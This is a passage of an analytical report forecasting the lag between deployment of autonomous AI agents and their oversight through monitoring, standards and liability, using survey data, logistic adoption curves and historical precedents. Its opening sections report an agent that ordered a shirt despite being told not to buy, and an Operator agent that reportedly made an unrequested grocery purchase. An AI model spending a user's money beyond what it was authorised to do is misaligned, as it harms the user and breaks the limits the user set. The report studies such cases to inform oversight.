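# Forecasting how far oversight of autonomous AI agents will trail their deployment

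## Defining agents, oversight and the lag to be forecast

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. It can log in to accounts, run code, send messages and spend money, and it carries on until it has finished the task or needs to ask something, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

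Oversight of agents has three strands: monitoring what they do, setting standards for how they should behave, and deciding who is liable when they do harm. The oversight lag is the time from a stated level of deployment to a stated oversight milestone. One way to forecast it is to look at how long it took to control earlier technologies that spread before anyone had worked out how to control them. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to inform a forecast, and the base rate is how often, or how soon, the outcome occurred in those cases. A base rate is of little use unless the dates are defined the same way in every case, and much of the writing about this delay leaves them undefined.

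### What an agent does

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. In a similar real case, OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery in February 2025 for a user who had asked only for a price comparison (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1028*). A safeguard should have made the agent ask for confirmation first.

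*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, checks the result, adjusts and repeats. Its behavior depends on the model, a "harness" of instructions and limits around the model, the tools the agent can use, and the environment it runs in. A fault in any of these could have caused the unwanted shirt purchase. The model may have misread "do not buy", the harness may have had no rule requiring confirmation, or the shopping account may have let any logged-in software check out. Which component failed matters when someone has to pay for the mistake.

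Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Staufer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires an agent to do most of a task independently, pursue a complex goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls without help), have the access to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. They also exclude products confined to one domain.

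A loose definition of an agent gives an earlier date for when many people are using agents, which lengthens any lag measured from that date. The definition at the top of this section falls between a loose definition and a strict one. It requires a goal and some independence, but it includes a single-purpose shopping agent because such an agent can misspend money as easily as a general one.

Agents can also take machine-speed actions, meaning actions they complete before a person can notice and intervene. If a shopping agent goes from search to checkout this quickly, a control that relies on someone spotting the problem will work only after the agent has spent the money.

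### The three strands of oversight

Monitoring means recording what agents do, with someone or something able to notice trouble and stop it. In the shirt purchase, the retailer has a record of an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Luitel points out that all three records can be accurate and still not connect the charge to the task. They also could not have stopped the order, so they fail the second half of the definition too. Luitel proposes attaching a task reference to every request and tying it to a digitally signed statement of the limits the user approved. The retailer would check the purchase against those limits before accepting it.

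Monitoring in this sense doesn't require a person to approve each step. Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that newer users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action. That may be good supervision when a programmer is at a screen, but it seems less likely to work for an agent that shops overnight, when its user may not be watching.

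A standard is a published, testable specification agreed by a recognised body. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed records of what a user asked for and approved, gives an idea of what a standard for agents might contain. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, notes that a signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's wishes or acted in the user's interest. A specification that tests for those things is much harder to write.

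Liability means the legal rules that determine who pays for harm an agent causes. Wagman lists several parties who might be responsible: the user, who may have been unclear; the provider, whose model may have misunderstood; the merchant, whose own agent may have bargained for a worse deal; the platform that put one option above another; and the company that processed the payment. No rule yet determines which of them is liable. A source in Fortune (2026) said in June that companies were still negotiating liability one by one.

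Wagman expects private standards to work well for identity and payments, where every company gains from compatible systems, and badly for liability, where every company would prefer someone else to take the loss. If that's right, oversight won't arrive in these three areas at the same time, and a single forecast for "oversight" would average over events that may be years apart.

### Why oversight usually comes late

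Legal scholars call the general pattern the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Adam Thierer, in a 2018 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to most regulation of technology, gives three causes: inventors keep combining existing technologies into new ones, people adopt new tools quickly and expect more of them, and governments have become worse at adapting. He takes the best-known formulation from the writer Larry Downes, who held that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

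Many technologies have come under control, so the claim that technology grows exponentially while law moves only in small steps is too strong to forecast with if taken literally. If it were true, the gap between them would widen forever and no technology would come under control.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave a reason why starting sooner doesn't by itself solve the problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage from his 1980 book that gave the dilemma its name. Early in a technology's life, people could control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". In a small example already involving agents, retailers accept a standing access token, which the shopper may have approved weeks earlier, as sufficient authority to buy. Replacing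 it with permission for each task would have been easier before so many shops built their checkouts around it, but at that point shoppers had no unwanted purchases to complain about.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to AI, and repeats the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. How much the dilemma constrains regulators remains an empirical question. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but far from absolute. In the article's words, "control does catch up", although regulators allowed millions of dirty cars on to the road before they started cleaning them up.

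The record was best where people already understood how the harm arose, or where a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the whole system, as in nuclear power and civil aviation. It was worst for newly discovered kinds of harm, for risks that depend heavily on how people react to a technology, and for technologies with no clear boundary. The article puts AI in this last group.

Agents fall partly on both sides. An unwanted purchase is a familiar harm with familiar remedies, but the same agent might later move money or request a prescription. Control over agents is also partly concentrated and partly dispersed. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a control inside the models would reach many deployments at once, much as in aviation. But the check that would have stopped the shirt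 order belongs at the checkout, where many retailers would each have to add it.

### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that the delay is often worthwhile, using the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Similarly, a regulator who waits keeps the power to act and learns more in the meantime, while acting early may produce a rule for the wrong problem. Rinehart also argues that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned, and counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts.

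This is a serious argument, but the option to wait keeps its value only if waiting produces information and acting later isn't much harder than acting now. Collingridge's dilemma directly challenges the second condition. The first isn't guaranteed either, because a regulator can wait for years and learn little if developers disclose little. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

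Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add a historical reason to be suspicious of calls for more evidence, which helped to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They propose that the first regulations should aim to produce evidence by making the risks easier to identify and study. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

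Collingridge's own advice was closer to Rinehart's than the usual citations of the dilemma suggest. According to Genus and Stirling, it included keeping options open and favouring decisions that people can later correct. A detailed technical mandate would fit neither writer's advice, but a duty to report incidents would fit both fairly well because it provides information without dictating anyone's design.

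A long lag doesn't prove that oversight has failed, because some of the delay may be worthwhile. If Rinehart is right about existing law, a court that applies an old rule to an agent provides oversight as much as a legislature that passes a new one, so counting only new AI statutes would overstate the lag.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The lag can be measured from first commercial release, when customers can first get the technology, or from mass adoption, when a quarter of the relevant users have it. First release is easier to date, but measuring from it includes years when almost nobody has the technology, and if the technology spreads slowly, those years can make up most of the lag. Mass adoption is closer to when harm becomes common, but its date depends on who the relevant users are. Companies and households may reach 25% adoption years apart, so forecasters who measure from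 mass adoption have to specify which population they mean.

The lag can be measured to the first response or to effective oversight. The first response is the first official or industry-wide action on a technology's risks. It need not be binding, so a government guideline or an industry body's code of conduct counts. Oversight is effective once a control covers most deployments and someone enforces it. This can happen long after the first response, and even years after a law is passed. According to *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026), the United States enacted the Dodd-Frank financial reforms 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, but effective implementation took 82 months.

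Each strand needs its own version of the effective milestone.

For monitoring, it is the point at which most deployed agents are monitored and their operators must report incidents. Voluntary safeguards alone don't meet this standard, however common they are. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls on its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. That is encouraging, but it is a share of actions on one supplier's service, not of deployments, and a safeguard doesn't guarantee that anyone will report a failure.

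For standards, the milestone is a testable standard that buyers or regulators require. Publication alone isn't enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a draft concept paper on agent identity and permission in February 2026, which counts towards a first response at most. The paper's proposed initial work covers agents inside organisations, so the shirt example would fall outside its scope for now.

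For liability, the milestone is a rule under which someone has paid. A bill, an unused statute or a goodwill refund doesn't count. One person quoted by Fortune imagined an agent buying an unwanted blazer from the Gap, and expected to go to the Gap for a refund whatever its terms and conditions said. The Gap might well pay to keep a loyal customer, but it wouldn't be paying under a liability rule.

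The rule can come from an industry as well as a legislature. Wagman's model is the card industry's EMV liability shift, which made the party that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain counterfeit-fraud losses. A similar binding rule for agents would count if it covered most deployments and shifted losses in practice.

Two starts and two ends give four possible lags for each strand. The longest runs from first release to effective oversight. The shortest runs from mass adoption to first response. It can easily be negative, meaning that oversight came first, since officials may issue guidance long before a quarter of users have the technology. In the 1970s, for example, biologists paused some recombinant DNA research while experts assessed the risks, and the work later went ahead under tighter laboratory rules.

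### Two existing measures of the lag

Attempts to pin the delay down are scarce, but two works from 2026 offer definitions meant for AI.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is about robots and other machines that combine AI with physical action. Liu divides the lag into three parts. The observational lag is the time it takes for deployment and its effects to become reliably visible. The institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. The distributive lag lasts until help reaches the affected workers or regions. The three often occur in that order, but Liu says they don't have to.

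Liu defines the lag as ending with a substantive response. A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. This standard falls between first response and effective oversight. A voluntary guideline wouldn't meet it, but opening a formal review would, even before the review had protected anyone.

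The observational lag corresponds roughly to monitoring, and the institutional lag to standards and liability. The distributive lag concerns wages, retraining and regional support, which lie outside oversight in the present sense. Liu's most useful addition is coverage, because a sector can respond promptly to reported deployments and still have a large lag if only a small share of deployments are reported. An end date for the lag therefore needs to state the percentage of deployments covered. Liu doesn't provide measured lags. The paper's one worked case is a warehouse review that starts when robot hours rise by more than 20% in a year while human hours in the same tasks fall by more than 10%, and Liu presents those thresholds as illustrative.

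Wedd does supply numbers. The Governance Lag Index uses four dates: the first documentation of a failure, the first non-binding framework that addresses it, the enactment of a law, and the point at which a regulator can enforce. It adds up the intervals between them:

GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

T_framework and T_enact each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. What remains is

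GLI = T_enforce − T_doc

The two middle stages do not affect the result. A failure that draws official guidance within a month gets the same score as one that draws none for five years, if enforcement starts on the same day. The separate intervals are worth recording, but the sum does not preserve them.

A more serious problem is that Wedd's table of precedents counts the lags for aviation and nuclear power from the accident, although the formula counts from documentation. The table gives aviation a lag of about 4.5 months, from the Lion Air crash in October 2018 to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. It gives nuclear power about four months, from the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 to the July shutdown that it treats as the response. But the table dates documentation of Three Mile Island to October 1979, when the Kemeny report appeared. That is three months after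 the shutdown, so the formula would make the lag negative.

The rows also have different end points. A regulator can ground an aircraft with powers it already holds, whereas the Dodd-Frank reforms had to be written, passed and applied, so there's no reason to expect the two to take a similar time. The AI row has the most demanding end point because it requires an enforced statute that specifically mandates technical protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI system reads. That lag is measured from September 2022 and had not ended by March 2026, more than 40 months later.

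In Wedd's table, the AI lag is longer than the two short precedents but had not yet reached the lag for the painkiller Vioxx (about seven years) or for finance (82 months). Wedd nevertheless concludes that the AI lag significantly exceeds the precedents.

That row is a censored case, meaning the record ends before the milestone occurs and gives only a minimum lag. A base rate should include censored cases, provided "more than 40 months" is not treated as 40 months. Dropping them would bias the estimate downwards, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

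Measuring the lag from deployment avoids part of the problem with Wedd's index. A product's release is public, whereas companies often find a flaw months before they publish it, as Wedd acknowledges. The other fix is to separate actions under existing powers from new laws when comparing cases.

### The lag as a distance between two curves

Even with consistent dates, a single figure for the lag can mislead, because adoption and oversight both spread gradually. A diffusion curve shows the share of potential users who have adopted a technology over time. It is usually S-shaped, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

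A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k_a(t − m_a)))

Here m_a is the midpoint, the date by which half of potential users have adopted agents, and k_a is the steepness. A second curve of the same form, O(t), gives the share of potential users whose agents are under effective oversight. Its midpoint is m_o and its steepness is k_o.

Adoption reaches a given level p at the date m_a + ln(p/(1−p))/k_a, and oversight reaches the same level at m_o + ln(p/(1−p))/k_o. The lag at level p is the second date minus the first:

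L(p) = (m_o − m_a) + ln(p/(1−p)) · (1/k_o − 1/k_a)

The first term is the distance between the midpoints, and the second corrects for any difference in speed. At p = 50% the logarithm is zero, so the lag equals the first term. If the curves are equally steep, the second term is zero and the lag is the same at every level. If oversight spreads more slowly than adoption, 1/k_o is larger than 1/k_a and the lag grows as p rises.

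The steepness, k, determines how many years the rise from 10% to 90% takes. The log-odds increase from −2.197 to 2.197 over that range, so the rise takes 4.394/k years.

As an invented example, suppose adoption takes 4 years to go from 10% to 90%, oversight takes 10 years, and their midpoints are 4 years apart. Then k_a = 1.099 and k_o = 0.439, so the bracket on the right of the formula is 2.276 − 0.910, or 1.365 using unrounded values. The table counts years from adoption's midpoint.

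| Level p | Adoption reaches it | Oversight reaches it | Lag L(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 year |
| 25% | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 years |
| 90% | 2.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 years |

An early measurement of this technology would correctly put the oversight lag at one year, and a late one at seven.

The vertical distance between the curves matters as much as the horizontal one. It is the unwatched share, meaning the share of potential users who have deployed agents without effective oversight. At adoption's midpoint, 50% have adopted and O(t) is 15%, so the unwatched share is 35%. It keeps growing for a while after that, even though oversight is expanding. Two years later, adoption is 90% and coverage is 29%, which leaves 61% unwatched, close to the peak.

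The formula fails at low values of p. The curves cross where L(p) = 0, which gives ln(p/(1−p)) = −4/1.365 = −2.93, or a p of about 5%. Below that level, the oversight curve lies above the adoption curve, which would mean that more people have supervised agents than have agents at all. This impossible result comes from the slower curve's long early tail, and comparing the curves in that region is meaningless.

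The start and end dates defined earlier are not at the same level of p. Mass adoption, at 25%, comes one year before adoption's midpoint. Effective oversight requires coverage of most deployments, so O(t) must exceed half of A(t), which in the example happens just under four years after adoption's midpoint. The lag from mass adoption to effective oversight is therefore about five years, which is longer than the gap between the midpoints and twice the lag at the 25% level.

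The logistic curve suits some strands of oversight better than others. Monitoring plausibly spreads from company to company, much as the agents do, although coverage may level off well short of 100%. Adoption of a required standard can jump when a regulator's deadline passes. Liability may jump further, since one appeal court ruling can change the legal position of every user in a jurisdiction at once. For a change like that, the lag is the difference between two dates.

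## Dating the spread of agents

Measuring the lag from mass adoption requires the date when a quarter of the relevant users had agents. No survey gives that date directly. Figures for agent use in 2025 and 2026 range from about 10% to more than 60%, sometimes within one survey, mostly because they measure different things.

### What the surveys count

Trial, production, share of work and autonomy are separate measures, and a high figure for one is weak evidence of a high figure for another. A company can try an agent and never deploy it. It can run one in production, meaning on real work, but only for a small share of what its staff do. It can also hand an agent a lot of work while a person still approves every action.

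The most quoted figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey (2025), which surveyed 1,993 people between 25 June and 29 July 2025 and found that 62% said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The respondents were individuals describing their employers, though people often repeat the figure as a count of companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) repeated the survey with 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and split the results into two groups by annual revenue. The pooled 2026 figures in the table were calculated by weighting each group by its number of respondents.

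| Organisations | Any use of agents, 2025 | Any use, 2026 | Scaling agents, 2025 | Scaling, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 70% | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| Under $1 billion | 58% | 59% | 21% | 22% |
| Pooled | 62% | 64% | 23% | 29% |

"Scaling" means expanding the use of agents in at least one business function, the closest these surveys come to measuring production use. The share of companies trying agents barely changed in a year, while the share of large companies scaling them rose by half. A forecaster who treated the 62% as the adoption rate would conclude that agents had reached most companies by mid-2025 and then stopped spreading.

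Even organizations that are scaling agents usually do so in only a few business functions. In 2025, no more than 10% of respondents were scaling agents in any single function. A year later, the highest shares were 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026).

The share of work that agents do is much harder to find. Gallup's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% of US employees used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Of those users, 16% used it for coding assistance and 16% for automation, each about 8% of all employees. Some of them will have used tools that only suggest code or follow a fixed script, rather than agents.

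Computing capacity is indirect evidence of how far agents have spread. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much more agent work the world's AI chips could run than a year earlier. *Data Insights*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, puts growth in general computing capacity at 2.6 times over the same period. Capacity limits how much work agents can do, but it doesn't show how much they do or for how many customers. A few heavy users could use most of it. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes one such group, the researchers at a company that makes agents.

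A shortage of computing capacity may also slow adoption. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. About a fifth of respondents to the 2026 McKinsey survey said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. But *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. If so, a shortage would probably delay the spread of agents rather than cap it.

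Anthropic's finding about experienced programmers and manual approval suggests that an agent's autonomy varies with the user. Autonomy affects how much damage a deployment can do before someone steps in, but not how many deployments there are, so it doesn't help to date adoption.

The spread of agents is best dated by their use in production, because an agent on trial usually has a limited budget and a curious person watching it, while one in production can misspend a customer's money.

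### Why official figures are lower

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI of any kind. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that do at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. That is lower than McKinsey's pooled figure for scaling agents, even though agents are only one kind of AI.

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) compares the Census figure with two other surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found 18% of firms using AI. A population survey found 41% of workers using generative AI at work. A survey of executives implied that 54% of workers were at firms using large language models and 78% at firms using AI of some kind. Allen thinks the biggest reason these figures differ is probably that the surveys sampled different groups and counted different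 things.

The Census Bureau's headline figure gives a four-person bakery the same weight as a national bank, so it mostly reflects small firms. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but together they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Consultancies mostly survey large firms, and 36% of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

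Weighting closes only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey. Its abstract reports that AI use rose from 18% to 32% when firms were weighted by employment. This accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the mix of firms in each sample, the wording and the person answering.

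The wording of a survey question can greatly affect measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI used in any business function. Allen's figures imply that adoption rose from about 6% to 10% in the year to September 2025 under the old question. Under the new one, it was 18% by the end of December. A logistic curve through the September and December figures would be around five times as steep as one fitted to the year to September, mostly because the question changed.

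The McKinsey survey has a similar problem. Respondents to the 2026 edition gave different answers about nearly the same activity depending on the question. When asked about agents by business function, 10% said they were scaling them in software engineering, but when asked about types of tool, about 20% said they were scaling software coding agents.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Vendors and consultancies also sell AI products or advice, and the people who answer their surveys are probably more interested in AI than those who don't. The official number isn't fully reliable either. Only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted responded, and EIG (2026), a US think tank, points out that workers may not know they are using AI when it is built into other software. A small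 retailer that didn't know its bookkeeping software had added an agent would answer "no".

### Using AI isn't the same as using agents

There are better data on the use of AI in general than on the use of agents, but the first may be a poor substitute for the second. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) gives shares of 45%, 23% and 10% from a survey of 23,068 employees a year earlier. Use outside work may be growing faster. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

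Most of this AI use doesn't involve agents. Gallup's respondents mainly use AI to write, search and work through problems, and Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms with AI use it only to augment workers' tasks.

General AI use sets a ceiling on agent use, because everyone who uses agents uses AI. McKinsey's levels look high against that ceiling. According to the Census Bureau, 37% of US firms with at least 250 employees use AI in any form, whereas 40% of McKinsey's large organisations were scaling agents. The populations differ, since a company with $1 billion in revenue usually has far more than 250 employees and McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries. Even so, it seems safer to rely on McKinsey for the trend than for the level.

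### How quickly earlier technologies spread

Forecasters can use historical data to judge whether a fitted curve is plausible. Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer ones sooner. This lag mostly measures how long a technology takes to reach a country. Agents reached most countries over the internet almost at once, so the spread of earlier technologies within countries is the more useful comparison.

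Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, measured how fast technologies spread within countries. They collected 5,990 national records covering 130 technologies, fitted a logistic curve to each record and kept the good fits. At the median steepness of 0.16 a year, a technology takes 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. Newer technologies spread faster, with the trend falling from 44 years for a technology first sold in 1743 to 7.2 years for one first sold in 2011. For digital technologies, the median steepness of 0.26 implies about 17 years.

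How fast a technology spreads also seems to depend on who adopts it. Greene and colleagues' medians imply that spread takes about 20 years for technologies that individuals adopt and 27.5 for those that firms adopt, but the order reversed when they held the technology's size and cost constant. No combination of characteristics explained more than 32% of the variation in speed, so averages like these are a poor guide to any one technology.

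Two features of the data limit their use for forecasting the spread of agents. Technologies that failed early rarely left records, so the sample leans towards successes. Greene and colleagues also dropped every curve steeper than 1.0 a year from their main analysis as potentially implausible, which excludes any technology that took less than 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90%. A very fast spread of agents would therefore have no precedent in the main sample, even if there were one in history.

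Generative AI can be compared more directly with earlier technologies. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who use the population survey behind the 41% figure above, found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, overall adoption was faster than for the personal computer or the internet, but adoption at work was only about as fast as for the personal computer. Companies have to change their procedures and buy licences, and agents require more changes than chatbots because they need access to company systems.

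### Fitting the curve

Two dated observations are enough to fit a logistic curve if they use the same measure and the curve's ceiling is fixed at 100%. The best available pair measures the share of large organisations scaling agents, which was 27% in 2025 and 40% in 2026. The midpoints of the two survey periods, 12 July 2025 and 21 May 2026, are 0.857 years apart.

On a logistic curve the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), rise in a straight line whose slope is k_a:

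ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.995

ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405

k_a = (−0.405 + 0.995) / 0.857 = 0.69 a year

The rise from 10% to 90% therefore takes 4.394/0.69, or about 6.4 years. That is slightly less than the 7.2 years Greene and colleagues' trend gives for a technology first sold in 2011. Agents seem to be spreading through large companies about as fast as the quickest recent technologies.

Mass adoption means 25%, which has log-odds of −1.099. The curve reached that level in May 2025, about eight weeks before the 2025 survey, since (−1.099 + 0.995)/0.69 = −0.15 years. It reaches 50% in December 2026.

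The next table shows the effect of changing one observation at a time by ten points. The two answers about coding agents differed by that much, which is more than the sampling error of about four points either way for the 595 large organisations in 2026.

| Change to the data | k_a | 10% to 90% | 25% reached | 50% reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 6.4 years | May 2025 | December 2026 |
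| 2026 figure is 50% | 1.16 | 3.8 years | June 2025 | May 2026 |
| 2026 figure is 30% | 0.17 | 25.6 years | December 2024 | April 2031 |
| 2025 figure is 17% | 1.38 | 3.2 years | November 2025 | September 2026 |
| 2025 figure is 37% | 0.15 | 29.7 years | September 2021 | February 2029 |

An error in the 2026 figure moves the mass-adoption date by about five months at most, because the 25% threshold is so close to the 2025 observation. An error in the 2025 figure can move it six months later or nearly four years earlier, though the earliest date can be ruled out because it falls before the release of ChatGPT. The 50% date is far less stable and can move by more than four years.

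The assumed ceiling matters less for mass adoption. If only 60% of large organisations ever scale agents, the 25% date stays in May 2025, but the 50% date moves to April 2027.

A consistent exaggeration is more worrying than a random error. If McKinsey's respondents overstated the odds of scaling by a factor of two in both years, correcting for this would lower the log-odds in each year by ln 2, or 0.693. The slope would stay the same, but every date would move later by 0.693/0.69, or about a year, putting mass adoption at large organisations in May 2026. There is some reason to suspect such an exaggeration, since the unadjusted curve puts 10% of large organisations past the trial stage by October 2023, before most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index existed.

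### Start dates for the forecast

For software work, the relevant users are organisations that write software, and three readings help to date their adoption.

McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* reports that 24% of respondents at technology companies were scaling agents in software engineering in mid-2025, and 31% in mid-2026. A curve through those points has a steepness of 0.41 and reaches 25% in August 2025. The 2026 figure comes from only 208 respondents, so its margin of error is about six points, nearly as large as the seven-point rise.

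In mid-2026, 31% of large organisations across all industries were scaling coding agents. There is no matching figure for 2025, but at a steepness between 0.41 and 0.69, the share would have reached 25% between August and December 2025. Among organisations of all sizes, the share was about 20% in mid-2026, and at the same steepnesses it would reach 25% between October 2026 and January 2027.

Technology companies and large organisations probably do most of the world's software work, so their dates should count for more. Their answers are probably exaggerated, however, so the estimate should be later than the dates they give. The estimated start date for software work is therefore the beginning of 2026, with a range from mid-2025 to mid-2027. The late end is roughly what the technology companies' date would be if they had stated double the true odds.

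The economy-wide estimate is the share of US firms with agents in production, and it starts from the Census ceiling. Just over 21% of firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed (2026). In McKinsey's pooled figures, 29% of organisations were scaling agents and 89% were using AI, so about a third of AI users had agents in production. Applying that ratio to the 21% gives about 7% of US firms. With firms weighted by employment, applying it to the earlier figure of 32% gives about 10%.

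The spread from there could be as fast as at large organisations (0.69) or as slow as in McKinsey's pooled sample (0.34).

| Starting point | 25% reached at 0.69 a year | 25% reached at 0.34 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% of firms, spring 2026 | August 2028 | November 2030 |
| 10% weighted by employment, end of 2025 | July 2027 | February 2029 |

The estimated start date for the whole economy is the end of 2028, with a range from mid-2027 to the end of 2030. The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that a third of AI-using firms have agents in production, because most firms in the Census survey are much smaller than those in McKinsey's. If only a sixth do, the latest date moves to about the start of 2033. The true date could be earlier than any in the table if ordinary business software gains agents without its owners noticing, as EIG's point about embedded AI suggests it might.

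2024 is a reasonable starting point for lags measured from first commercial release, since most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index date from 2024 or 2025. Household adoption needs a separate date, which surveys of general AI use can't provide.

The two mass-adoption dates are about three years apart, which affects every forecast that uses them. A monitoring rule that took effect at the start of 2028 would be two years late for software work but a year early for the economy as a whole.

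## Collecting timelines from the web, cloud computing, smartphones and connected devices

Agents are too new for most oversight milestones to have happened, so a forecast of the lag has to rely on timelines from older technologies. Four of the closest precedents are online shopping, cloud computing, smartphones and internet-connected household devices. Each gave software large-scale access to money, personal data or equipment, and criminals soon exploited it.

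Each timeline has up to seven dates: first commercial release, mass adoption, first large breach, first response, required standard, binding law and first enforcement. Dates are for the US unless the text names another place. Binding law means a new rule that covers the technology, but first enforcement includes action a regulator took under an older law. Laws and standards have exact dates, while the years for mass adoption are estimates.

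### Online payments and personal data

Online shops began taking card payments around 1995. In June 2000 the Pew Research Center found that 22% of American adults had bought something online, which puts mass adoption at about the start of 2001.

The first large theft, from the music shop CD Universe, came slightly earlier. The shop had traded online since 1996 and held roughly 300,000 customers' card numbers, according to Time's *Extortion on the Internet*. A hacker demanded a ransom and, when the company didn't pay, posted card numbers on a website on 25 December 1999. InternetNews' *Recent CDuniverse Breach Wasn’t Company’s First* reported that visitors downloaded more than 25,000 of them before the site went offline on 9 January. CD Universe wouldn't say when it had first learned of the theft.

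US law had capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges since the 1970s, so banks and merchants bore most of the cost, and the payment industry had a reason to act before any legislature did. According to SC Media's *How Visa made a safer internet*, Visa launched a security programme in 2000 because its executives were worried about criminals exploiting the internet. The programme became mandatory in June 2001 for every business that stored, processed or transmitted Visa card data.

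Identity theft hurt people in a way that card fraud usually didn't, because a thief with someone's name and social security number could open new accounts that the victim never saw. Skinner (2003) reports in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* that victims usually found out 14 months after the theft and spent an average of 175 hours trying to restore their identity. The companies that had lost the data rarely told them, partly from embarrassment and partly from fear of losing business. Opponents of disclosure laws replied that companies already bore most of the financial cost. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (a working paper, final version 2011), cite industry estimates that put the companies' share at around 90%, not counting the time victims spent.

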